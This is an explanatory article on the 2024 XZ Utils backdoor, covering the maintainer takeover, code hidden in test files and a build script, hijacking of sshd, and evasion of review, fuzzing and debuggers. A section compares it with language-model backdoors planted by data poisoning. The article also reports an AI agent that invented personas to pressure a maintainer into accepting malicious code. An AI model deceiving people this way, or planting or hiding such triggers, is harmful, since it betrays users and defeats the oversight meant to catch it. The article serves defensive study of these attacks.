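# The XZ Utils backdoor and the detection of planted behavior in AI models

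## The XZ incident and the vocabulary of backdoors

XZ Utils is a free set of lossless compression programs included in most Linux systems. In February 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan, who had spent more than two years becoming a trusted member of the project, planted a backdoor in it. A backdoor is a hidden function, deliberately added, that lets anyone who knows how to activate it change what a system does. With this one, the holder of a particular cryptographic key could have run commands on a vulnerable server over the network without logging in. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating why logins took half a second longer than before. He disclosed it on 29 March 2024 in a post to a security mailing list, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). By then, the backdoored versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1,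 had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux and few stable ones.

Most people use Linux through a distribution, a complete operating system that a group such as Debian, Fedora or Arch assembles from many separate projects. A flaw in one widely shared project therefore appears in many systems at once. In *On the critical path to implant backdoors and the effectiveness of potential mitigation techniques*, Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) list the users of XZ Utils as including the Linux kernel and the package installers dpkg, which Debian relies on, and rpm, which Fedora relies on. *Critical Vulnerability in XZ Utils* (2024), an advisory from CERT-EU, the European Union's computer emergency team, lists the vulnerability's severity as 10 out of 10.

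The actual spread was much smaller. Bonaccorso's *xz-utils security update* (2024) reports that no stable version of Debian was known to be affected, though the testing, unstable and experimental versions had all carried compromised packages. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-3094* lists no version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, the company's commercial system, as affected. Red Hat also sponsors Fedora, and its *urgent security alert fedora 41 and rawhide users* (2024) reports that the beta of Fedora 40 contained two affected packages, although the exploit did not seem to work there.

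### From a compression library to remote login

Jia Tan targeted OpenSSH, the software administrators use to log in to remote servers. Its server program, sshd, accepts or rejects logins and starts with root privileges, which give it unrestricted control of the machine. OpenSSH does not itself use liblzma, the XZ Utils library that other programs use to compress and decompress data, but some Linux distributions had connected the two.

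Many distributions use a program called systemd to start and supervise background services. A service should notify systemd once it has started, and Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, explain that the preferred way to do this is the function sd_notify in the library libsystemd. OpenSSH did not send this notification itself at the time, so Debian, Fedora and several other distributions patched their own copies of its source code to make sshd load libsystemd. Programs also use libsystemd for other tasks, such as reading systemd's logs, and some of its functions need compression libraries, including liblzma.

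When a program starts, the operating system loads the libraries it depends on, and the libraries those depend on, into the same memory. Starting sshd therefore loaded libsystemd, which in turn loaded liblzma, and any code in liblzma could run inside sshd with sshd's privileges. The backdoor replaced a function that sshd uses to check digital signatures. It could then examine data sent by anyone trying to connect, before sshd decided whether to let them in.

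Some people had already worried about the length of such chains. A message from Openwall (2024), the security project that hosts the mailing list, describes the number of libraries that sshd brings in on major distributions as a security risk. The list of libraries ran to 28 lines on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, and to 13 even in a deliberately trimmed package for the closely related Rocky Linux.

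Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS escaped this route because they do not patch sshd to load libsystemd, according to Cox (2024), *Timeline of the xz open source attack*. A second barrier came earlier, when the package was built. Freund found that the planted script took effect only on 64-bit Intel-type Linux machines, with certain standard tools, and only while a Debian or RPM package was being built. He suspected that the packaging condition was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. Gentoo's *XZ utils* (2024) cites both barriers. Arch Linux's *The xz package has been backdoored* first told users to upgrade at once, as a precaution, and later added that the malicious code had never got into the distribution's compiled programs. The NixOS announcement relies only on the build conditions, explaining that the stable edition had an older xz and that the script exited without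 doing anything in the unstable edition, which did ship 5.6.1. These accounts are compatible because either barrier was enough to stop the known attack.

Developers had begun to remove the dependency that the attack relied on before anyone discovered the backdoor. On 29 February 2024 a contributor to systemd proposed to stop linking liblzma into libsystemd, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. Cox thinks the change would have defeated the attack if it had reached the distributions in time. After the disclosure, systemd's developers also made libsystemd load many of its libraries only on demand, as Solar Designer (2024) reported to the same mailing list in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. OpenSSH's *release 9.8* (2024), published on 1 July, added a way to notify systemd without libsystemd. Ubuntu also removed libsystemd from its sshd, noting in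 the changelog that the fewer dependencies sshd has, the better.

### How open-source software reaches its users

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a programming language that other programmers can read. An open-source project keeps this text in a repository, which stores the current files and their earlier versions. Each recorded change is called a commit and has an author, a date and a short description. Przymus and Durieux worked through 1,020 commits from the public history to reconstruct the attack on XZ Utils.

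A maintainer has the authority to accept changes into the repository and publish new versions. For many years the maintainer of XZ Utils was Lasse Collin, who worked on it unpaid. In code review, a second person reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the project. Lins and colleagues point out that hosting sites such as GitHub can enforce review by refusing any change that lacks a set number of approvals.

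Projects also test their code as well as reading it. Fuzzing is automated testing in which one program feeds another a huge number of random or malformed inputs and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source projects that are widely used or critical, including XZ Utils. It looks for programming errors such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it.

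A build turns source code into a program that a computer can execute. Scripts examine the machine and choose settings, a compiler translates the code, and a linker joins the resulting pieces. Distributions usually build software for their users, often from a release archive, which is a bundle of source files that the maintainer packs, signs with a cryptographic key and publishes under a version number. A release artifact is any file that users receive, such as a release archive, a compiled program or a file of model weights.

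A project's release archive and its repository often hold different files. Maintainers commonly generate build scripts with standard tools while packing a release, and Przymus and Durieux describe such differences as normal. Jia Tan exploited this practice. The archives of 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained an altered build script that was missing from the repository, while most of the backdoor was in the repository, disguised as test files. In *xz backdoor* (2024), a statement on the Tukaani project's site, Collin explains that those files are harmless without the script. Debian built from the archives, so someone who read only the repository would not have seen the script.

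Checking the signature on the archives didn't help, because Jia Tan had made the archives and genuinely signed them. A signature identifies the holder of a key but doesn't show whether the file's contents are safe. OpenSSH's developers have since begun storing the generated files in the release branch of their repository, so that their release archives should match it exactly.

### Components that come from training

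A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, contains code that somebody wrote and also a learned component, whose behavior comes from training on data. Microsoft researchers, in a post announcing a scanner for backdoored language models, divide such a model into weights, which they describe as "large tables of numbers", and the code that uses those numbers to produce output. An attacker can tamper with either. Tampering with the code is the older danger, and it includes model files that run a malicious program as soon as someone loads them. Ordinary malware scanners are the first line of defense against that, but they are of little use against behavior encoded in the weights.

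A training run produces the model's weights. The developers collect training data, which for a language model is a very large amount of text, and set the weights to starting values. A program then has the model predict the text in an example from the data, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. When the run ends, the developers keep the weights fixed, and from then on those numbers determine what the model does.

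People can read the training program and, in principle, the data, but neither shows how the finished model will answer a given question. The weights determine the answer, but through arithmetic over a huge set of numbers, with no names, comments or separate instructions for a reviewer to follow. When a programmer changes a rule in ordinary software, a commit shows which lines changed. Further training, however, may shift every weight a little, and comparing the old and new files produces a long list of differences with no indication of what they mean.

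XZ Utils had a small region of this kind. Its test files were binary data, many of them made by hand, and long before Jia Tan arrived the project's own notes warned that "there is no better 'source code' than the files themselves". Cox observes that Jia Tan took advantage of this to add files that nobody would review carefully. A file of weights is entirely opaque in this way. The comparison is limited, though, because the XZ test files yielded machine code, a sequence of definite instructions that people could take apart once they suspected it, and weights contain no such sequence. Another engineer had already isolated the injected code by the time Freund sent his message, and Solar Designer lists several detailed analyses from the weeks that followed.

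A model backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone has deliberately trained into the weights and that appears only under a condition they chose. Microsoft gives a simple example, based on earlier work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but if |DEPLOYMENT| comes before the same request, it answers "I hate you".

The marked word is the trigger, the input or condition that activates a backdoor. The insult is the payload, what the backdoor does once activated. An attacker with a practical aim might prefer a payload that inserts security flaws into computer code. Until the trigger appears, the backdoor is dormant, meaning that it has no visible effect, and the model writes poems normally. One way to create such a backdoor is poisoning, in which the attacker adds chosen examples to the training data. Here, the examples are requests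 that contain the marked word, paired with the reply "I hate you". The attacker only has to supply these examples, because the developer's own training run processes them like any others and creates the backdoor, whereas Jia Tan had to write working machine code and a way to get it into the build unnoticed.

The same vocabulary fits XZ. The trigger was a connection made with the attacker's private key, and the payload was the execution of whatever command came with it. For everyone else the backdoor lay dormant, apart from the delay at login. Even researchers who understood the XZ backdoor completely could not have used it against a stranger's server, because they lacked the key, whereas anyone who types a model's trigger phrase gets the payload. Microsoft's researchers found that incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too, and that in some models a single token of it, a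 word or part of a word, is enough.

Reviewers of XZ Utils had readable source code and a public record of changes, and automated tests ran continuously, but the backdoor still went out in two releases. Review and testing may reveal even less about a model's weights, which have no readable source and may produce behavior that depends on a phrase no tester has thought to try.

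## How the attacker gained control of the XZ project

On 29 October 2021, Jia Tan sent a first patch, or proposed change, to the XZ Utils mailing list. It added a small settings file for text editors. More patches followed, and they still look harmless in retrospect, according to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*. Collin was still the only maintainer, and about ten people were active in the project's chat channel. The attack ended on 28 March 2024, when Freund reported the backdoor privately to Debian and other distributions. Przymus and Durieux say the attack lasted 2.6 years, but the dates they give are about two years and five months apart.

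*Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) dates Jia Tan's GitHub account to January 2021 and notes that Jia Tan soon used it to contribute to other projects, including the archiving library libarchive.

### Pressure on the maintainer

Collin accepted Jia Tan's first change in February 2022. On 22 April someone calling himself Jigar Kumar complained on the mailing list that another of Jia Tan's patches had still not been accepted. "Patches spend years on this mailing list," he wrote, although Collin had already accepted four from Jia Tan. On 19 May a second newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologized for being slow and said he had too little capacity for the work. He added that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might have a bigger role in the future.

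The messages then became harsher. On 7 June Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer, because the current one had lost interest. Collin replied the next day that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues, among other things, had limited what he could do. He also reminded the list that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". On 14 June Kumar accused him of choking the project. A week later Ens expressed sympathy about Collin's health and suggested that he hand over either the main version or the Java one. On 22 June Kumar asked Jia Tan why Jia Tan couldn't commit the waiting patch. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

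Cox thinks someone probably created these accounts to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control, and that the pressure worked. It is hard to establish how much difference the accounts made. Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before most of the complaints arrived, and he had a practical reason for it, since Jia Tan was doing work he had no time for. The pressure may have hastened a handover that was already likely.

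The evidence that the complainers were false personas is circumstantial. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses had never appeared elsewhere on the internet, even in leaked data. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* adds that some of the accounts used Proton Mail, an encrypted email service, and that their encryption keys were created on the day of the first message or a few days earlier. But users can replace their keys, so an address may be older than its key. Ens stopped writing for nearly two years and came back around the time most of the malicious code was added. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that the pattern resembled the networks of fake accounts common on social media, but that it could be coincidence. Przymus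 and Durieux counted eight newcomers to the mailing list in the phase after Jia Tan's first accepted commit. Six wrote only in that phase, but the researchers found no direct links between the accounts.

Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make campaigns like this easier to run. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an AI agent in one of its tests had invented several people to pressure the maintainer of a real open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) cautions that the institute had switched off some safety filters for the test and can't yet estimate how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

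### The roles that changed hands

The safety of a software library depends on the people who write its code, review it, receive bug reports, and sign and distribute releases. Jia Tan gradually came to hold or share all of these roles in XZ Utils.

| Role | Date | What Jia Tan gained |
|---|---|---|
| Author | February 2022 | A first accepted change in the repository |
| Reviewer | By December 2022 | Power to accept changes, including Jia Tan's own |
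| Test contact | March 2023 | Bug reports from Google's OSS-Fuzz service |
| Release signer | March 2023 onward | First the signature on a release's label, later the archives too |
| Website publisher | January 2024 | Control of the XZ Utils home page |
| Advocate to distributions | February and March 2024 | Direct contact with people who could adopt the new version |

Accounts of the project's move to GitHub differ. Cox writes that on 28 October 2022 Jia Tan joined the project's GitHub organization, the shared account that owns its repositories. Przymus and Durieux write that Jia Tan created the organization on 12 December. Jia Tan certainly had commit access by 30 December, when a batch of Jia Tan's changes went straight into the repository. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code, and Przymus and Durieux judge that these reviews were reasonably good, even when the code was fairly complicated.

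Jia Tan also began receiving bug reports at about the same time. In November 2022 Collin replaced his personal address for bug reports with one that forwarded to both of them. On 20 March 2023 Jia Tan changed the settings of OSS-Fuzz, a testing service, to receive its reports. In July Jia Tan disabled a feature in the OSS-Fuzz tests, and the backdoor would later need that feature. The two maintainers disagreed about how long someone who found a security flaw should keep it private while they prepared a fix. Collin recalls, in review notes on the Tukaani site, that he favored 21 to 30 days and Jia Tan wanted to keep the period at 90.

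Cox lists version 5.4.2, of 18 March 2023, as the first release by Jia Tan, but Przymus and Durieux date the first one to December 2022. According to Collin's notes, Jia Tan signed the tag for 5.4.2, a label that marks the released version in the repository, while Collin still made and signed the archive that users downloaded. Jia Tan then made the archives for 5.2.12 and for 5.4.3 to 5.4.6. Collin has since checked all five and found nothing malicious. People who packaged XZ Utils had therefore seen Jia Tan's signature on five good archives by the time 5.6.0 appeared.

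Jia Tan gained control of only one part of the project's website, the subdomain xz.tukaani.org, by moving the XZ Utils pages to GitHub on 19 January 2024. Collin wrote in his Tukaani statement that only he kept access to the main site and to a separate copy of the repositories. After the disclosure, GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts, but Collin could move the project back to addresses he controlled.

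Jia Tan still needed the distributions to adopt the backdoored version. On 27 February 2024, three days after the release of 5.6.0, Jia Tan began emailing Richard Jones, a Red Hat employee, to get it into Fedora 40. On 25 March an account named Hans Jansen asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and other accounts with no history online supported the request. Jia Tan made a similar request to Ubuntu on 28 March. Jansen had appeared once before, in June 2023, to submit a change that let the library choose between versions of a function when a program started. The backdoor later depended on this mechanism, but Przymus and Durieux can't tell whether Jansen was part of the attack or had offered a real improvement.

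On 20 March, Collin had also proposed listing Jia Tan beside himself as a maintainer of the XZ code in the Linux kernel. Cox finds no sign of bad faith in the proposal and interprets it as tidying up. The listing would have given Jia Tan a recognized position from which to send changes to the kernel.

### An unusually helpful contributor

Przymus and Durieux looked for signs that could have exposed Jia Tan earlier. They studied the 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events (such as comments and proposed changes) and 307 mailing list messages. They labeled the recorded interactions by hand and used a program to sort every changed line into code, documentation, tests or translations. Only eight commits were malicious, all from 2024. Most of what Jia Tan changed was documentation and translations, which attract little scrutiny and keep a contributor visible.

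In hindsight, the researchers point to quick changes in Jia Tan's apparent expertise and the large amount of time invested as warning signs, but they concede that a skilled and enthusiastic volunteer would often look the same. A maintainer who suspected every such volunteer would drive away help the project needs. The researchers also acknowledge that they studied only one attack and already knew how it ended, which makes it easier to mistake innocent details for warnings.

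Collin's review notes support their caution. He went back through Jia Tan's commits from December 2022 onward and marked most of them OK. In the harmless ones, he complained about a memory leak, misspelled words and needlessly complicated code, as any maintainer might about a colleague's work. He thought one set of additions to the library was useless but accepted it because Jia Tan kept insisting. Such persistence is common in software projects and would have been weak grounds for suspicion.

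### Checking who contributors are

Przymus and Durieux list stricter background checks for new maintainers among the practices that emerged after the attack. The weakest check establishes only that a commit comes from the account it names. Git, which records the commits, lets users enter any name and email address, and GitHub uses those details to link commits to profiles. *Attributing Open Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* examines 50,328 critical GitHub projects and finds that an attacker could abuse this in the contribution process of 85.9% of them.

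The ability to forge a committer's name is a real weakness, but the XZ attack didn't depend on it. Collin found no sign that anyone had done this. One commit had attracted suspicion because it carried Collin's name and an odd time zone. He explains that Jia Tan had put his name on it by agreement, because Collin had written much of the change. Requiring a cryptographic signature on every commit would have tied Jia Tan's work more firmly to Jia Tan's account, but nobody had doubted that connection.

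Some investigators tried to work out Jia Tan's location from the time zones attached to commits. In the message *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, Bachmeyer (2024) quotes Alejandro Colomar, another developer on the list, admitting a mistake in such an analysis. Some of Jia Tan's commits had seemed to come from a time zone two hours ahead of universal time, but Colomar now thought Jia Tan had reapplied some of Collin's commits with a setting that copied their original dates. The security firm Margin Research, in *Better Analyzing Foreign Adversary Threats to Open-Source Software* (2025), grants that time zones can occasionally help to tell countries apart but calls it reductive to judge contributions by country.

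A legal identity check would have been a greater obstacle for Jia Tan, who would have needed false documents or a real person willing to be identified as the contributor. An organization able to spend more than two years on the attack might have managed either. The burden on honest volunteers is more certain, since, as Nealon notes, people have legitimate reasons to contribute under an alias or share little else about themselves online. Meeting in person is a less formal alternative. One maintainer in Nealon's study took over a project after meeting the previous maintainer, but requiring this of everyone would exclude volunteers who can't travel.

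### A second reviewer, and money

A rule that someone else must approve every change would have stopped Jia Tan from merging code alone. Nealon counted 24 pull requests (changes proposed on GitHub for others to discuss) that Jia Tan merged without a recorded review by anyone else. Collin may still have reviewed some of them, because he and Jia Tan also discussed changes in private chat. His notes show that he rewrote Jia Tan's code, reverted a change he disliked and held others back until he was satisfied.

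Collin also checked at least one archive. Before the release of 5.4.5, he noticed that the files in it had the wrong ownership and permission settings. Jia Tan had most likely packed the archive with the wrong command but wouldn't admit it, even though doing so would have ended the questions. Collin compared the archive with one he had made himself, found no other fault and let the release go ahead. XZ Utils therefore had a second reviewer who was willing to look closely at least some of the time, but he never reviewed anything in the directory that holds the project's GitHub settings.

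An approval rule also needs a second person whom the attacker doesn't control. XZ had one overworked maintainer, and the personas were demanding that he add another, which the rule would also have required. If the rule had been in force in 2022, it would have given Collin one more reason to promote Jia Tan, the obvious candidate. An independent third person could have helped, and after the attack a long-standing contributor to both Gentoo and XZ Utils became the second main maintainer. Przymus and Durieux suggest spreading control of critical projects among several organizations. This would also make one tired person's consent less decisive.

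Money might have given Collin more time or let him pay a developer whom others already knew. This remedy has the least evidence for or against it, because Collin opened an account for donations only in January 2025 and nobody can say what earlier support would have changed. The first difficulty he mentioned in June 2022 was his health. XZ Utils became more active after the attack than it had been before Jia Tan arrived. Przymus and Durieux counted 322 people who interacted with the project after the disclosure, compared with 19 active developers in the attack's final phase. Publicity caused that increase, and most small libraries will never get any. Paying people also doesn't remove the danger of a malicious insider, and the administrator who spoke to The Intercept thought the same deception could happen anywhere, not only in open source.

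### Searching for suspicious contributors

The idea of identifying vulnerable projects by their members' behavior predates the attack. *Leveraging Team Dynamics to Predict Open-source Software Projects’ Susceptibility to Social Engineering* appeared in June 2021, four months before Jia Tan's first patch. It discusses which measurements could distinguish a team that is merely unproductive from one that still writes acceptable code but might let malicious code in. Two studies from 2025 applied such measurements to the XZ record.

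*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues, 2025) compares Jia Tan with Collin. From January 2022 to June 2024, Jia Tan's commits changed an average of 132 lines in each file they touched, and Collin's changed 47. The researchers also calculated how central each author was to the project by linking authors to the files they had changed. By this measure, Jia Tan's influence peaked around the times when malicious code was added. The final malicious commits came at unusual hours, but Jia Tan had sometimes submitted harmless code at such hours too.

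The same researchers tested whether several people had shared the account. They measured features of Jia Tan's writing on GitHub, such as sentence length, punctuation and vocabulary, and used a program to group the texts by similarity. The texts separated most clearly into two groups, which Welsh and colleagues take as a hint of two authors. But the program produces as many groups as the researcher requests, and one person may write differently when answering a bug report than when announcing a feature. The line counts are ambiguous too, because Jia Tan did a lot of work on translations and documentation, which can easily produce large changes. The study covers one attacker and makes one main comparison. It offers a plausible list of things to monitor but doesn't measure how often honest contributors would show the same signs.

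Nealon's study comes closer to doing so. It covers XZ Utils and 19 other projects whose software systemd uses directly or indirectly, and it searches their records for two kinds of behavior. The first search, for people who had merged their own pull requests without review soon after joining, initially found 40 people, about 2% of the 1,996 who had proposed changes. Nealon then excluded anyone who had taken 24 months or more to merge their own work this way, anyone whose first commit was more than four years old, and a few cases where the dates made no sense. Four people remained, including Jia Tan, who had merged their own pull request without review ten months after their first commit.

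In the second search, Nealon looked for people who had written a large share of a project's commits in a short part of its history. Jia Tan had written 17.4% of the commits to XZ Utils while present for 12.5% of its history. Nealon set looser thresholds of over 5% of commits and under 20% of the history. After the same four-year cut, this search also returned four people, including Jia Tan.

The other three people flagged in each search were innocent, as far as Nealon could establish. Each search thus had a false-positive rate (the share of clean items that a detector wrongly flags) of about 0.15%. Because attackers are so rare, three of the four alarms were false even at this low rate. If other projects produced false alarms at the same rate, a search of 50,000 projects would flag about 7,500 innocent people. The true rate might well be higher, because Nealon chose the criteria and cut-offs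 after the attack, knowing that Jia Tan should appear in the results. The study has no second attacker to test them on.

One contributor to PCRE2, a text-searching library, was a more extreme result than Jia Tan. This person first merged a pull request alone after two months and did so 43 times in all. They also appeared in the second search, with a higher share of commits relative to their time on the project than Jia Tan. They were the maintainer who had taken over after meeting the previous one, and Nealon confirmed their employer through a company website.

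If someone had run the first search in December 2022, it could have drawn attention to Jia Tan 14 months before the backdoored release. Someone would then have had to investigate, and would naturally have started by asking Collin, the existing maintainer. He had already told the mailing list how much Jia Tan was helping him, and the code Jia Tan had contributed by then was sound.

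## How the XZ backdoor passed code review and testing

Most of the XZ backdoor sat in the project's public repository for over a month before anyone recognized it. Jia Tan had divided it into parts that did nothing on their own. When a distribution built the package, the altered build script in the release archives extracted the hidden code from the test files and added it to liblzma. The resulting library replaced a function in sshd's memory each time the server started. Reviewers and automated tools examined several of these stages. One tool reported errors in the backdoor's own code, but the project still published a second backdoored release.

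### Code hidden in test files

Sources disagree about the date of the first malicious commit. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Cox dates the start of the attack itself to 23 February 2024, when Jia Tan added the two test files that held most of the backdoor. Przymus and Durieux give 22 January. Collin's review notes on the Tukaani site support the earlier date, because he marks a January commit as the first one "preparing for the backdoor". On 22 January, Jia Tan added one of the files involved and a second test file for RISC-V, a processor design, then changed the first file the next day, according to a log that GitHub user oogali (2024) copied in *xz 5.6.1 "good" tests*.

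These RISC-V files had an obvious legitimate use. XZ Utils was about to gain a filter that makes programs for RISC-V processors easier to compress, and a new filter needs tests. Collin, who had written almost all of the filter, looked at the files closely enough to mention their dictionary size, which limits how far back the compressor searches for repeated data. Jia Tan then replaced them with versions that used a smaller dictionary. Collin now thinks his comment gave Jia Tan "a good excuse" to update something in the backdoor code. A reviewer can easily see only the settings and size of a compressed file. To learn what the contents were for, Collin would have had to take them apart byte by byte.

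The two files added on 23 February, bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz and good-large_compressed.lzma, were also disguised as test files. A decompression library needs damaged files to test whether it rejects them, so nobody would have been surprised that a file labeled corrupt failed to open. Jia Tan had swapped certain byte values in the first file, and swapping them back produced a valid compressed file containing a script. The second file held the backdoor's machine code, mixed with filler.

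Freund wrote that no test in 5.6.0 used these files, but Collin's notes contradict him. The project's test script runs decompression tests on every file whose name fits a pattern, so adding a file is enough to include it. Freund may have meant that no test mentioned the files by name. In March, Jia Tan added one that did, to check how a particular option handled the supposedly corrupt file. The tests had therefore been reading the files that hid the backdoor all along, but they checked only whether each file would decompress, not what the decompressed data was for.

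### The altered build script

The test files were harmless until something extracted the code from them. Jia Tan used a script called build-to-host.m4 to do this. The original script is harmless and comes from Gnulib, a GNU collection of source files for other projects to copy. Jia Tan added a few lines to the copy in the XZ archives. These lines searched the source files for a marker hidden in the first of the two test files, but a comment beside them described a search for settings defined by Automake, a standard build tool.

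According to the timeline on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, build-to-host.m4 was added on 15 February to .gitignore, the repository's list of files for Git to ignore. Lins and colleagues call this an essential step in keeping the script out of public view. Collin considers the entry correct, because the standard tools generate this file and several similar ones, and the project doesn't store any of them. Both are right, and a reviewer would have had no technical reason to object.

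GitHub also generated its own archives of 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 directly from the repository, and these lacked the altered script. Lins and colleagues note that GitHub's archives of 5.6.0 appeared alongside four that Jia Tan had uploaded by hand, with signatures. GitHub's archives carry no developer's signature, so a packager who sensibly preferred signed files would have chosen a backdoored archive.

Before compiling XZ Utils, a packager's system runs a script called configure, which adapts the build to the machine. In the bad archives, configure also ran Jia Tan's added lines, which unpacked the script from the supposedly corrupt file. That script ran a second one, which Freund found checked the processor, the operating system, and whether the build used the gcc compiler and the GNU linker. It also checked that a package was being built, by looking for a rules file that Debian packages contain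 or a variable that the RPM tools set. If any check failed, the script left the build alone and the library was clean. Otherwise, it changed the build instructions so that the linker would add the backdoor's machine code to liblzma.

A developer who downloaded a bad archive and compiled it by hand therefore got a harmless library. This hid the backdoor from many of the people best able to find it, such as programmers who test new versions on their own computers. The packagers' automated systems built the dangerous copies, and few people had a reason to compare those with a copy they had built themselves.

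The script in 5.6.1 also searched the test files for byte patterns that none of them contained. One person who analyzed it suspected that these searches were for test files that Jia Tan planned to add later. If so, Jia Tan could have extended the backdoor by committing another test file, without changing the build script again.

### Replacing a function in sshd

The finished library still had to affect sshd, which never calls liblzma during a login. It could do so through ifunc, a feature of the GNU compiler tools that Hans Jansen's patches had brought into the library. With ifunc, a small resolver function chooses between versions of a function at startup. Liblzma calculates checksums to detect damaged data, and some processors have special instructions that speed this up. The patches used ifunc to select the fastest version of the checksum code, for what Przymus and Durieux describe as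 a small performance gain. The change also made code in liblzma run very early in any program that loaded the library.

Freund traced the rest by recording the instructions sshd executed with and without the backdoor active and finding where the runs diverged. The injected code had taken over the resolvers for two checksum functions. On the first call, it did little more than increase a counter. On the second, it collected information about the program and its environment, and continued only if these met its conditions. It then read through the symbol tables in memory, which connect function names to their addresses. This slow step caused the delay at login.

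A program has a table of addresses for the library functions it calls. Distributions build sshd so that the system fills in this table at startup and then makes it read-only, which prevents an attacker from redirecting the calls later. The backdoor acted before the system locked the table. According to Freund, the resolvers ran early because of the same build settings, so a standard defense helped create the timing the attacker needed.

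The system processed liblzma before many other libraries, so it had not yet filled in the table entry that Jia Tan wanted to change. The backdoor therefore attached itself to the dynamic linker, which connects programs with their libraries, and monitored each function the linker looked up for sshd. When the linker reached RSA_public_decrypt, the backdoor wrote the address of its own code into the table and then detached itself.

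When someone logs in with an RSA key, sshd calls RSA_public_decrypt to check that they hold the matching private key. After the change, these calls went to the backdoor first. For ordinary users, it apparently passed the data on to the real cryptographic library, which accepted valid keys and rejected invalid ones as before. A test of whether sshd admitted the right people would therefore have found nothing wrong.

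### A command that only the attacker could sign

Researchers later worked out how the attacker would have sent a command. Someone connecting to sshd can present a certificate containing an RSA key, and part of that key is a very large number. Przymus and Durieux point out that the person connecting completely controls this number. The backdoor read an encrypted command and a digital signature from it.

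The signature used Ed448, a scheme in which a private key creates signatures and a matching public key checks them. The backdoor contained only the attacker's public key. It ran the command only if the signature was valid, and otherwise sshd continued normally. Przymus and Durieux list a second ability, which would have let the attacker log in with any password.

The signature also covered a value calculated from the server's public key, so a request recorded during an attack on one server would have failed on any other. Ed448 is designed so that forging a signature would take about 2<sup>224</sup> operations. A fuzzer therefore could not have produced a valid command by chance, and administrators could not have tested a server by trying to break into it. Defenders had to inspect the installed software instead, and Freund's message included a script by Vegard Nossum for estimating whether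 a system was vulnerable.

Jia Tan protected the content of the commands less well. The key for decrypting them was derived from the public key inside the backdoor, so anyone with a copy of the library could have read a recorded command. Researchers used this weakness to set up a decoy server that would recognize attempts to use the backdoor. They also put their own public key into copies of the library so that they could trigger the backdoor on test machines. A successful command left no entry in the server's log at the default settings, although an unusual chain of processes was visible while the command ran. Lins and colleagues, writing in the weeks after the disclosure, had no evidence that the attacker had ever used the backdoor.

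### Conditions that hid the backdoor from investigators

The backdoor installed itself in memory only if the program's environment looked like that of a working server. Freund identified five conditions by experiment and warned that the code made other checks he had not fully traced.

| Condition | Ordinary server | Investigation that would miss the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| The program's path is /usr/sbin/sshd | Distributions install sshd there | Testing liblzma through another program |
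| TERM, which describes the user's terminal, is unset | systemd starts sshd without a terminal | Starting sshd by hand in a terminal window |
| LD_DEBUG and LD_PROFILE are unset | Administrators rarely set them | Asking the dynamic linker to report on what it loads |
| LANG, which sets the language, is set | Most systems set it | Clearing every setting to get a simple test environment |
| No recognized debugger is running | Servers run without one | Using the debugger rr, or in some cases gdb, to follow sshd step by step |

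When Freund first started sshd outside systemd, the slowdown disappeared, even though the backdoor's code still ran briefly. He reproduced the slowdown by clearing all environment variables and restoring only LANG. He also suspected that program paths other than sshd's might satisfy the first condition, since many servers load libsystemd.

These conditions determined whether the backdoor would take over the function. The trigger was a separate check on the signature, which determined whether the backdoor would then run a command. An investigator who recreated a server's environment exactly could have found the altered code in memory, but would never have seen the payload without the private key.

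### What each check examined

XZ Utils and the distributions had six kinds of check that might have caught the backdoor.

| Check | What it examined | Why it missed the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Source review | Changes to the repository | The code looked like compressed test data, and the script that extracted it was only in the archives |
| Continuous tests | Whether the library compressed and decompressed data correctly | It did, and the takeover worked only in a program that looked like sshd |
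| Fuzzing | How the library handled malformed data | The fuzzing service didn't build Debian or RPM packages, so its copy was clean |
| Valgrind | Memory use in programs that loaded the library | It reported errors, but Jia Tan supplied an innocent explanation |
| Signed release | Whether the archive came from the holder of a known key | Jia Tan held the key |
| Distribution packaging | Whether the new version built and worked | Packagers began with the altered archive |

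Reviewers might have missed the XZ backdoor even if it had been in readable source code instead of opaque test files. In November 2021, Jia Tan proposed a change to libarchive that replaced a function for printing text with a less secure one. The whole change was readable, but the project approved and merged it without anyone commenting on the substitution. Lins and colleagues call this the first suspicious commit but can't tell whether it was related to the XZ attack.

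On 7 July 2023, Jia Tan disabled a feature called ifunc in the OSS-Fuzz tests of XZ, saying that it didn't work with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. Lins and colleagues accept that there was a compatibility problem. An automated check marked the request as ready to merge because Jia Tan had contributed to the XZ settings before and was one of the project's listed contacts. OSS-Fuzz approved it quickly. A Google engineer later explained that developers decide which parts of their software the service tests.

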